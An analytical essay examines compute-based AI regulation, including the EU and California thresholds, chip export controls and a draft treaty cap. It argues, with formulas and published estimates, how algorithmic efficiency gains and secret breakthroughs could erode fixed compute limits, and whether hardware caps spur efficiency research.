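# Secret algorithmic breakthroughs and the limits of compute-based AI regulation

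## Compute-based regimes and the case against them

Compute-based regimes regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling, counting or watching the hardware that developers need to build and run it. "Compute" means the computing work that goes into an AI system, or the machines that do that work. The European Union, the United States and several American states already have such rules, and some researchers want a treaty that would go much further. One of the main objections to all of these approaches is that a better training algorithm can produce the same AI with less hardware. A developer who found a good enough algorithm and kept it secret might build a dangerous system without owning enough chips to attract attention.

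A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train it, a developer runs it over data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until it performs well. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Totals are written as powers of ten, so raising the exponent by one means ten times as much work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Hardware is measured by its speed, usually relative to Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. An "H100-equivalent" is any amount of hardware that matches that speed.

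Compute is one of three technical ingredients of AI, alongside data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues argue that it is the easiest of the three for a government to control, for four reasons. Large amounts of it are detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed but cannot do the same with talent. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. When the paper appeared, Taiwan's TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced.

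These properties are useful to regulators because compute affects what an AI can do. Measures of performance improve fairly smoothly as training compute grows, a regularity known as a scaling law, and developers have spent more on compute as a result. Sastry and colleagues cite figures showing that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years.

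Regulators focus on training because running a trained model takes far less hardware. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability, may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a single cluster of a few chips to run. A trained model is also a file that its owner can copy, and the owner could hardly prove to a suspicious rival that no copies remained.

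### Three kinds of regime

The mildest regimes use a reporting threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer must take precautions and give information to the authorities or the public. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model trained with more than that in total is presumed to be a model with "systemic risk", according to the consolidated text of July 2026 in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The developer of such a model has extra duties to evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity, according to *EU AI Act*, an online compliance guide. Commission guidelines use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to the summary in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*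 (2025).

Under Article 51, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, whatever its training compute. The article also directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, including in response to algorithmic improvements.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting that much compute would have cost at least $100 million at early 2024 prices. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers, but nothing yet obliges a laboratory to accept an audit (Moses, *California State Politics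 AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The state gets most of its information from the developers' own disclosures. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties (La Nación, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI laws too (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Neither the EU nor California bans training above its threshold.

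Export controls apply to chips instead of training runs. On 7 October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations, and put strict controls on the equipment and software for making advanced chips. It updated the rules a year later. Sastry and colleagues describe the controls as an attempt to slow a rival's technological progress, especially in the military, with an exception for consumer products such as gaming chips. The controls aim to keep the rival behind, and they set no ceiling on what a Chinese laboratory may train with the hardware it has.

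A treaty cap would be far stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, drafted the full text of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that using present methods to build AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks could well end in human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops general AI from advancing. They concede that the political will for this does not exist. The core of the draft is a set of numerical limits.

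| Limit in the draft agreement | Value | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | The developer must report the run beforehand, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibition on further training of an existing model |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition on the training run |
| Covered chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents of speed, or the memory of 16 H100s (1,280 GB) | The owner must keep the chips in a declared facility, under monitoring |

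Some developers have already exceeded the Strict Threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because they wanted a buffer against better algorithms. The separate limit on post-training exists because the weights of many strong models are already public. A treaty can't recall those weights, but it might stop people from improving the models much.

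The cluster limit helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Running at 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An owner outside the monitoring system could therefore train small models freely, but training at the prohibited scale would be impractical. To stop people from splitting a large cluster into small ones, the draft treats chips as a single cluster if they share a site, work on a job together, or have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second in total. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and say the cluster limit might have to fall to eight. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, for reasons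 that are part of the case against compute limits.

Another proposal of this type, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would create an international agency with the power to lower the compute limit as algorithms improve.

### The argument in five premises

The case against compute-based regimes comes down to five claims:

1. Better algorithms lower the compute that a dangerous model needs.
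2. Limits on hardware raise the reward for finding such algorithms.
3. The research that finds them needs little hardware.
4. Whoever finds one can keep it secret.
5. Monitoring will miss the research, and the training run that uses it.

The argument depends on some of the five claims more than others. If algorithms improve in the open, a fixed compute limit gradually becomes less effective even if the other claims are false. Secrecy and weak monitoring make this worse because nobody sees the limit failing. The rewards would only speed up the process, so a reader could reject that claim and still accept the rest. Barnett and Scher, who press several of these points hardest, want a treaty cap, and they raise the weaknesses of compute limits to show what else a treaty would have to contain.

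Better algorithms weaken compute-based regulation by reducing the compute a dangerous model needs. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a method yields per unit of compute, and "effective compute" is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, measured against a base year. If a dangerous model would take D FLOP with the base year's methods, and efficiency has since risen by a factor of A, the model now takes D/A FLOP. A cap at L FLOP keeps that model illegal only while D/A is greater than L. A hidden cluster stays harmless only while D/A is greater than the number of FLOP it can perform before someone finds it. Barnett states the same two conditions without algebra, saying that dangerous models must need large, monitored clusters and that models below the threshold must stay safe.

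If D were 10^26, a figure used only for illustration, the draft agreement's cap of 10^24 would fail once methods became 100 times more efficient. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform about 5 × 10^23 operations, so the cluster limit would fail once methods became 200 times more efficient. Nobody knows the true D, and estimates of A's growth range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

A treaty cap suffers most from this, because it has to keep a fixed level of capability out of everyone's reach. Sastry and colleagues distinguish between absolute and relative capability. A given level of performance gets cheaper to reach every year, but the best models still go to those with the most compute as long as scaling keeps improving performance. That is some comfort to a chip exporter who wants to stay ahead and to a regulator who mainly wants to hear from the leading companies, but not to anyone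 who thinks a particular capability must not exist at all. Reporting thresholds do lose coverage as capable models fall below them. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

Export controls are the most vulnerable regime when judged by the incentive they create to find better algorithms. A company that stays under the EU threshold saves some compliance work, which is worth little compared with the commercial value of a better algorithm. Sastry and colleagues accept that scrutiny of large training runs could push people towards algorithmic research, but they doubt that it adds much, since the incentives are "already very strong". A laboratory subject to export controls, by contrast, cannot simply buy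 more of the best chips, no rule forbids it to do efficiency research, and its government may be eager to help. Under a treaty cap, the reward for cheating might be larger still because no competitor would be advancing, but the cheat would also risk prison or worse.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an earlier study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Eight is half of what the draft agreement would let anyone own without declaring it, so the finding directly undermines the cluster limit. Scher also notes that many ideas that work in small experiments disappoint at scale, and that checking them takes more hardware, which is easier to detect. Reporting thresholds are hardly affected, since they were never meant to catch small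 experiments. Export controls can still limit how far a country exploits a discovery, even if they cannot stop its researchers from making one.

Regulators can respond to an efficiency gain only if they know about it. The Commission can amend the EU threshold, and the draft agreement would let the head of its technical body tighten limits for thirty days without waiting for its member states. Secrecy weakens the treaty cap most, but it also weakens export controls. American laboratories with more chips can use a Chinese laboratory's method only if that laboratory publishes it.

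Algorithms are hard to control because they are small and easy to copy, which should also make them hard to keep secret. Scher observes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are difficult to secure. This is in some tension with the premise that a breakthrough would stay secret. But a leak would not make a compute cap work, because the authorities and every other potential violator would learn of the algorithm at about the same time.

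Missed projects matter more when a regime is meant to provide more certainty. Barnett notes that comprehensive monitoring is less relevant to regimes built on legal liability or companies' reports, because governments that choose them have accepted less assurance. A treaty between rivals requires more, because each side has to believe that the other has no hidden programme. Military sites closed to inspectors will raise suspicion even if they contain nothing illicit, so the cap could collapse even if neither side violates it.

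### Three possible violators

The whole chain looks more or less plausible depending on who would carry it out. Scher's paper on verification considers three kinds of actor, and they would break the rules in quite different ways.

A covert state programme is the most capable kind of evader. It would be good at security, it might have data centres that no inspector knows about, and the authorities might not suspect that it exists. It can afford hardware, so it doesn't need research to be cheap, but it does need to keep the hardware hidden. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem for verification. Recruitment could still expose the programme. Plausible estimates put the number of researchers who matter at the frontier in the thousands or tens of thousands, and Barnett suggests that a government could struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed. Recruitment would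 become a less useful sign if AI systems took over the research.

Established laboratories are the opposite case. Scher's examples include OpenAI and DeepSeek, which are known to the authorities, very good at AI development and generally law-abiding. It is hard to establish what such laboratories do with the chips they have declared, because forbidden experiments may resemble permitted work. Reporting thresholds also chiefly concern these laboratories, since few others can pay for a run of 10^26 operations.

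The remaining possibility is a small group with few resources, such as rogue academics with an ideological motive. Scher expects them to make progress slowly, or through an entirely new approach to AI, if they make any. This group features in the most dramatic version of the argument, but it also faces the largest compute shortfall. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^23 operations in three months at the draft agreement's assumed speed. To match GPT-4, now an old model, in that time, the group would need methods about 160 times as efficient as those used to train it. Making a discovery on a small cluster is much easier than exploiting it there. Scher therefore expects violators with small hidden clusters to try to run their larger training jobs on monitored hardware, where inspectors reviewing the code might notice an unfamiliar method.

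## How efficiency gains erode a fixed compute limit

How long a fixed compute cap lasts depends on how far below the dangerous level it starts and how fast training methods improve. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g every year. A model that takes D FLOP today will take D/g^t after t years, and it fits under a cap of L FLOP once that figure has fallen to L. Solving for t gives

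t = ln(D/L) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio D/L is the cap's safety margin.

In the earlier illustration, a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP and the draft treaty's cap is 10^24, so the margin is a factor of 100. The table gives the result for four published estimates of g, both for the cap and for an undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Years until the model fits under the cap | Years until sixteen H100s could train it in a year | Years that a tenfold breakthrough removes |
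|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of twenty, but the lifetimes differ by less than a factor of four because the rate enters through its logarithm. The cap does too, so lowering it tenfold adds only the time in the last column. A tenfold error in D changes the lifetime by the same amount. At 3× a year, the cap lasts 6.3 years if the dangerous model actually needs 10^27 FLOP, but only 2.1 years if it needs 10^25.

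### Where the estimates come from

The 3× figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed how well about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard collections of text. The researchers started with a scaling law that relates prediction error to a model's size and the amount of its training data, and let the value of each parameter and each piece of data grow exponentially with the year. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% range 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell about 2.7-fold a year. This figure is now historical and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain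 from algorithms, while physical compute grew roughly a million-fold. The researchers were wary of that extrapolation because they saw no single saving of even 10,000-fold in their data.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured progress with tests of ability instead of text prediction. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one capability scale because most such tests become too easy within a year or two. To separate the contribution of better methods from that of extra compute, they used three families of Llama models. Models in each family share a training recipe but differ in compute, and each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 points of capability. After subtracting the contribution of compute, they found that better methods had added 0.297 points a year to frontier models. The compute needed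 to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

That first step relies on only twelve Llama models, and the estimate varies a lot by model family. Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. Tracking the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models raised the central estimate to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

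The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted the treaty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that someone has already reached. Its author, Scher, set capability levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, Scher identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and calculated how fast the compute needed fell. The median rate is 16× a year. A weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, is 57×, rounded to 60×.

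Each of these slopes is based on only a handful of models, and estimates for single levels ranged from 2× to almost 30,000× a year. Scher's overall guess is 20×, with an 80% range from 2× to 200×. In the comments on the full post, a critic argued that the result came from two models trained with very large amounts of compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. When Scher reran the numbers without them, the average fell to 44×, the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections remain. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and some of the scores of recent reasoning models come from using more compute when they run, which training figures leave out. But the critic accepted that 3× is too low for catch-up progress, and forecast that the compute needed for one level of the index would fall almost 13-fold in the year to September 2026, compared with Scher's forecast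 of 20-fold.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each analysis counts. Scher includes post-training and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues excludes distilled models. Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. The essay also argues that most of the measured gains may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Its author, who worked on the 2024 study, acknowledges that the study wrongly assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. One critic thinks correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. The essay's best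 guess for all training is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about 4× in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The rate that applies to a cap depends on whether anyone has already built the dangerous model. If someone has, the catch-up rates apply, because violators would know that such a model is possible and might have published methods to follow or a stronger model to copy from. If the cap came in time, no such model exists, and distillation can't take a developer beyond the best model available to learn from. The lower estimates, roughly 3× to 10×, then seem the better guide. At those rates, the cap in the example would last between two and four years.

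Even those rates may be too high for a strict treaty, because researchers measured them when anyone could work on algorithms, publish the results and try them on ever larger amounts of hardware. Under a cap with a ban on research, fewer people would be looking for improvements, and they would have less hardware to test ideas on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some of the measured gains come from methods that help mainly at large scale. Epoch AI lists the effect of a compute shortage on progress as an open problem. If a shortage cut the rate to 1.5× a year, a number chosen only to show how much the rate matters, the cap would last eleven years. AI systems that did the research themselves could instead raise the rate.

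Barnett thinks that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That follows only if the margin is small or progress is very fast. Even at the 60× rate, a hundredfold margin would last about a year. The measured rates apply better to reporting thresholds, because these leave everyone free to do the research.

### Sudden breakthroughs

Gundlach and colleagues describe algorithmic progress as long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. If ordinary progress improves efficiency by a factor of g each year, a single breakthrough that cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of J shortens the time a cap remains effective by ln(J)/ln(g) years. In the example, a tenfold breakthrough halves that time because it reduces the margin from 100× to 10×. The same breakthrough removes more time when ordinary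 progress is slower, about two years at 3× a year compared with seven months at 60×.

Gains of about this size have happened. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimates that the transformer, the 2017 architecture behind today's main language models, was worth 7.2 times as much compute, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, though the 95% range runs from 3.3 to 46. According to a table in Epoch AI's essay, early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. A hundredfold gain in one step, enough to make the example cap ineffective on the day of its discovery, would be new. In the largest comparison that Ho and colleagues cite, the transformer achieved a 61-fold saving on a translation task over a system three years older.

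Adding a breakthrough on top of the yearly rate can double count progress, because the average rates already include past breakthroughs such as the transformer. Adding it separately makes sense if the discovery is larger than usual, or if its owner keeps it secret, so it never appears in the public trend.

Steady progress of 3× a year compounds to a factor of 59,000 over a decade, which erodes a fixed cap far more than any plausible single discovery would. But this progress is public, so an authority could keep the margin at 100 by dividing its cap by three every year, at least until the cap became too low to enforce. Barnett places that point where one consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. A secret tenfold breakthrough would cut the margin to 10 without the authority knowing. The margin therefore has to be larger than the biggest gain someone could plausibly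 hide, even if the authority revises the cap every year.

### Why the largest developers stay ahead

Better algorithms also help whoever has the most hardware. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Some of that drop came from cheaper chips, which the paper also counts. Cheaper chips don't erode a cap written in FLOP, but they make a hidden cluster easier to afford. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model over time.

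One model has three groups: large investors at the frontier, companies with mid-sized budgets, and individuals or academics with little compute. Each group keeps its spending constant and receives every efficiency improvement at the same time. The large investors reach a new capability first, and the others follow in order of budget. By the time the smaller groups reach it, the large investors have developed more advanced capabilities.

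The erosion formula also gives the time a developer with less compute needs to match what a leading developer can do today. If efficiency grows 6× a year, a developer with 10^24 FLOP can match what a rival does today with 10^26 after 2.6 years. By then the rival's 10^26 FLOP will achieve what takes 10^28 today, so the gap in effective compute will still be a hundredfold. Heim and Pilz call this delay a critical period in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Governments can use it to prepare, and leading developers can use their stronger models to build defences, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

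This supports the regimes that depend on relative capability. If new dangers appear first in the largest training runs, a reporting threshold that covers those runs will cover the developers who encounter the dangers first. Equal improvements on both sides also leave a chip exporter's lead intact. Heim and Pilz say only that oversight of large investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

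A treaty cap has no such support. The access effect erodes the cap, and the performance effect makes things worse, because a developer who trains at exactly the legal maximum gets a more capable model every year. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate this gain at about 0.3 points a year with compute held fixed, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The actual frontier advanced by 0.55 points a year. On those figures, freezing compute while research continued would have slowed the frontier by a little under half, and legal models would still improve about every two years by as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5. A cap also stops the leaders from training the stronger models that were supposed to provide the defence.

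Pilz and colleagues accept much of this. They write that compute oversight and defensive AI may both be inadequate if models let individuals do great harm, or if models above some level of capability are inherently uncontrollable. Governments might then need moratoria on certain kinds of research. They also note that a lead loses its value where performance reaches a ceiling, as it did in reading handwritten digits, and that defence can be much harder than attack. For example, a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

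The assumption that everyone shares the improvements matters most for secret breakthroughs. Pilz and colleagues expect private discoveries to widen the leaders' advantage, since the largest investors employ many of the best researchers. That tendency is plausible, but a smaller laboratory could still make the discovery. If it had a hundredth of the leader's compute, it would need a private method more than a hundred times as efficient to overtake the leader. It would need a much smaller efficiency gain to reach a fixed level of capability that the leader had already passed.

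### Compute as a measure of danger

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, makes a more basic criticism in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a number written into law is likely to pick out the wrong models. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) makes a similar criticism of the EU's threshold. Ansari considers it problematic that lawmakers had to assume that developers can measure and report training compute reliably, that 10^25 FLOP separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will continue to do so.

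A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models while also missing capable ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10^26, which could overload regulators and burden developers whose models are nowhere near the frontier. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the abilities that required 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would require only about 1.2 × 10^23 by 2028, far below the threshold.

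Defenders of thresholds reply that critics expect too much of them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concedes that thresholds are imprecise and says their purpose is to pre-select models for closer attention, such as capability tests. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call them one tool among many, with capability thresholds as a supplement. This reply works well for the EU and California, where a wrong classification usually leads to some needless paperwork or a missed report, but less well for a treaty cap, where the threshold itself determines whether a training run may go ahead.

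Heim and Koessler also see promise in measuring effective compute, which would adjust a threshold to account for better algorithms. But a developer with a secret method would appear far less advanced than it was, even if it reported its physical FLOP truthfully.

### Running a model for longer

Training thresholds also miss improvements that come after training. Reasoning models often do better when they work longer on a problem. Developers call this inference scaling, since inference means running a trained model. Ord (2025) warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that inference scaling might make a model trained below the compute threshold as powerful as models above it. If running a model longer makes up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute, it weakens a cap as much as a tenfold algorithmic breakthrough would.

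Ord also says that returns to running compute flatten out, and that getting past each plateau takes substantial research. A user who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its normal running compute might be unable to use most of it. Adding running compute to the legal threshold would be awkward, because a model's legal status would then depend on how people used it. Ord suggests that a second, lower threshold alongside the one at 10^26 FLOP might keep part of the approach workable.

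Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort, so the 16× to 60× range already includes some substitution of inference compute for training compute. Adding a separate allowance for inference scaling to those rates would count that substitution twice. The 3× rate doesn't include any of it, because that rate covers only pre-training.

Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of inference scaling may be feasible only on large clusters, which a strict regime would already be monitoring. But Scher cites research in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each, and no cluster limit would prevent computing on that scale. The critic of Scher's post replied that running costs matter for the hardest tasks that today's models can usefully do. Monitoring large clusters could therefore do a lot to stop a project that needs thousands of copies of a model working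 for months, such as automated AI research, but very little to stop someone who needs a single success.

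## Whether hardware limits make efficiency research pay more

Critics of compute limits claim that a cap on hardware would make better algorithms more valuable to developers. If they are right, the cap would fail sooner than measured rates of algorithmic progress suggest, because the cap itself would cause some of the progress that makes it ineffective.

Sastry and colleagues raise the possibility that hardware limits encourage efficiency research. They argue that restricting one part of the supply chain puts pressure on other parts. For example, developers without the best chips look for ways to use larger numbers of worse ones, and a country cut off from foreign chips has more reason to build its own supply chain. They doubt that scrutiny of large training runs would add much to the incentives for algorithmic research, which are already strong. A cap might add more, because unlike scrutiny,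 it would limit how many chips developers can buy.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) call the existing incentives "indirect and insufficient". They want limits on computation because limits would reward efficiency, and they cite the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek as a developer that responded to scarce chips by becoming more efficient. They note that the energy needed to train frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2020. This is weak evidence that developers neglect efficiency, because a developer can work hard on efficiency and still use more energy by training bigger models. The same paper reports that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold.

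Their cap-and-trade proposal also adds a reward that an ordinary cap lacks, because companies can sell the allowances they don't need. A small company with an efficient method can therefore earn money from its larger rivals, whereas a developer under a treaty cap would have nobody to sell its unused compute to. The way companies get allowances matters too. Bornstein and Bedi cite research on emissions trading which found that allowances based on a company's past pollution do less to encourage investment in efficient technology.

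### Induced innovation

Economists have debated a similar question for almost a century. In the chapter *Distribution and Economic Progress* of *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks argued that a change in the relative prices of labour, capital and other inputs is "itself a spur to invention", and that the inventions economise on whatever has become expensive. He used this to explain why most inventions seemed to save labour. Capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, which made labour relatively expensive.

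Some of these "induced" inventions are profitable only at the new prices, while others would have been profitable at the old prices too, but the price change prompted someone to look for them. Hicks thought the second kind was probably uncommon, and most likely to matter where producers had kept to old methods for a long time.

Most of the algorithms that worry critics of compute caps would be worth developing even without a cap. A method that trains the same model with a tenth of the compute is useful to a company with 100,000 chips as well as to one with sixteen. A cap can bring about such a discovery only if developers were previously neglecting it, and frontier AI developers readily adopt new methods. A cap seems more likely to encourage methods that save compute by using more of something else. For example, a laboratory that once found it cheaper to buy more chips might have engineers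 spend months rewriting low-level code, or pay experts to select training data by hand. Some of these methods may already exist, in which case the laboratory could adopt them quickly.

Scarcity may also change which technologies people develop without increasing innovation overall. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2001) describes two opposing effects. The price effect encourages inventions for scarce inputs, because the goods made with them sell for more, while the market size effect encourages inventions for abundant inputs, because each invention can be used with more of the input. For example, a method that halves training costs saves $500 million on a billion-dollar run but only $5 million on a ten-million-dollar run. Lecture slides for MIT's *14.452 Economic Growth* describe the market size effect as often the stronger of the two.

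In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu (2009) finds that scarcity of an input encourages technological advance overall if new technology lowers the input's marginal product, meaning the extra output from one more unit of it, and discourages advance if new technology raises it. In models where machines take over workers' tasks, each new machine tends to make an extra worker less useful, so a labour shortage can speed up invention. Most standard models of economic growth give the opposite result. Bornstein and Bedi rely on the Porter hypothesis, which holds that environmental regulation makes companies more innovative, but Acemoglu considers its theoretical foundations unclear.

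Algorithmic efficiency multiplies compute, so economists call it a factor-augmenting technology. In Acemoglu's model, scarcity can encourage this kind of technology only if other inputs are poor substitutes for the scarce one (an elasticity of substitution below one). The scarce input must also account for a small enough share of income. With constant returns to scale and an elasticity of one half, that share has to be below 50%. Chips may well be hard to replace, but a developer whose output depends mostly on chips could still fail the second condition.

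Even when scarcity improves technology, the improvement may not make up for the lost output. In one of Acemoglu's worked examples, a minimum wage of 5 replaces a market wage of 4. Employment falls by about half, and an index of technology rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Net output can rise or fall, depending on the other assumptions.

Some historical evidence supports Hicks's idea. *Factor prices and induced technical change in the industrial revolution* (2022) found that British producers responded to changes in relative prices largely by adopting labour-saving technology. But these producers had growing stocks of capital and abundant energy to use in place of workers. An AI developer under a compute cap would have to rely on researchers, data and time, and it is unclear how far these can replace chips.

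### A simple test

For a single developer, Acemoglu's condition reduces to a short formula. Suppose the developer has effective compute E, and V(E) is the value to it of what it can build with that amount. A 1% improvement in efficiency raises E by 1%, so it is worth about one hundredth of

E × V′(E)

where V′(E) is the value of one more unit of effective compute. This holds with or without a cap. The cap simply lowers E, so it makes efficiency research more rewarding only if E × V′(E) is larger at the lower E. For that to happen, value has to level off faster than a logarithm as effective compute grows.

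The table applies the test to three invented value curves, assuming a cap that cuts effective compute from 100 to 25. It also shows the value of a breakthrough that quadruples efficiency.

| Value curve V(E) | E × V′(E), no cap | E × V′(E), with cap | Fourfold breakthrough, no cap | Fourfold breakthrough, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √E | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 |
| ln E | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 − 100/E | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |

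With the square-root curve, extra compute stays valuable even at large scale, as it might for a company in a market where the best model wins most of the customers. The cap halves the reward for efficiency research because the developer has less hardware to use the improvement on. Acemoglu's analysis gives the same result for all power functions, including the square root.

With the logarithm, every doubling of effective compute adds the same value, so the cap doesn't change the reward. In the last row, value levels off at 10. A developer without a cap is already close to that ceiling and has little to gain from improvements. The cap leaves the developer further below the ceiling, where improvements add more value, and the reward quadruples. An army that needs a model just good enough for one task might have a curve like this.

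Nobody has measured how the value developers get from compute changes as compute grows. Ho and colleagues (2025) found that capability on benchmarks rose by a fixed amount with each proportional increase in compute. If developers valued every point of capability equally, their value curve would be logarithmic, and the claim that limits raise the reward for efficiency research would be wrong. But a few points may be worth far more at the top of the scale than at the bottom, for instance if they allow a model to do AI research. That would bring the curve closer to a square root, and a cap would then reduce the reward. The claim holds only for a developer that would have been nearly satisfied without the cap, and today's leading laboratories don't seem to be.

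### Where the effort goes

Efficiency research could grow even when each improvement is worth less. A developer can get more effective compute by buying chips or by improving its methods, and a hardware cap limits how many chips it can buy. Suppose a company spends 80 of its budget of 100 on chips and 20 on efficiency research, and a cap limits its chip spending to 20. If it moves a quarter of the 60 this frees into research, its research budget rises from 20 to 35. This assumes that investors leave the money in the company, which they might not do if the cap also reduced its expected profits.

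AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay on what happens when a policy restricts training compute, doubts that developers would switch in this way. Its author guesses that researchers who work on scaling up training can't easily move to algorithmic research, and that lack of money isn't what limits that research. The author also asks why a laboratory would have been making much less algorithmic progress than it could. A reader replied in the comments that frontier developers may be too busy getting any benefit from the largest available clusters to worry about efficiency. If so, restricting compute could lead them to make a backlog of efficiency improvements. Neither offers data, but the reader at least identifies what developers would have been neglecting.

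The effect on research also depends on what is limited. If regulators cap the size of each training run, a company keeps all its chips and can use them for thousands of small experiments instead of one enormous run, which makes research easier. A limit on the number of chips leaves less compute for everything, including experiments. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total compute that companies use for internal research, as a way to slow algorithmic progress.

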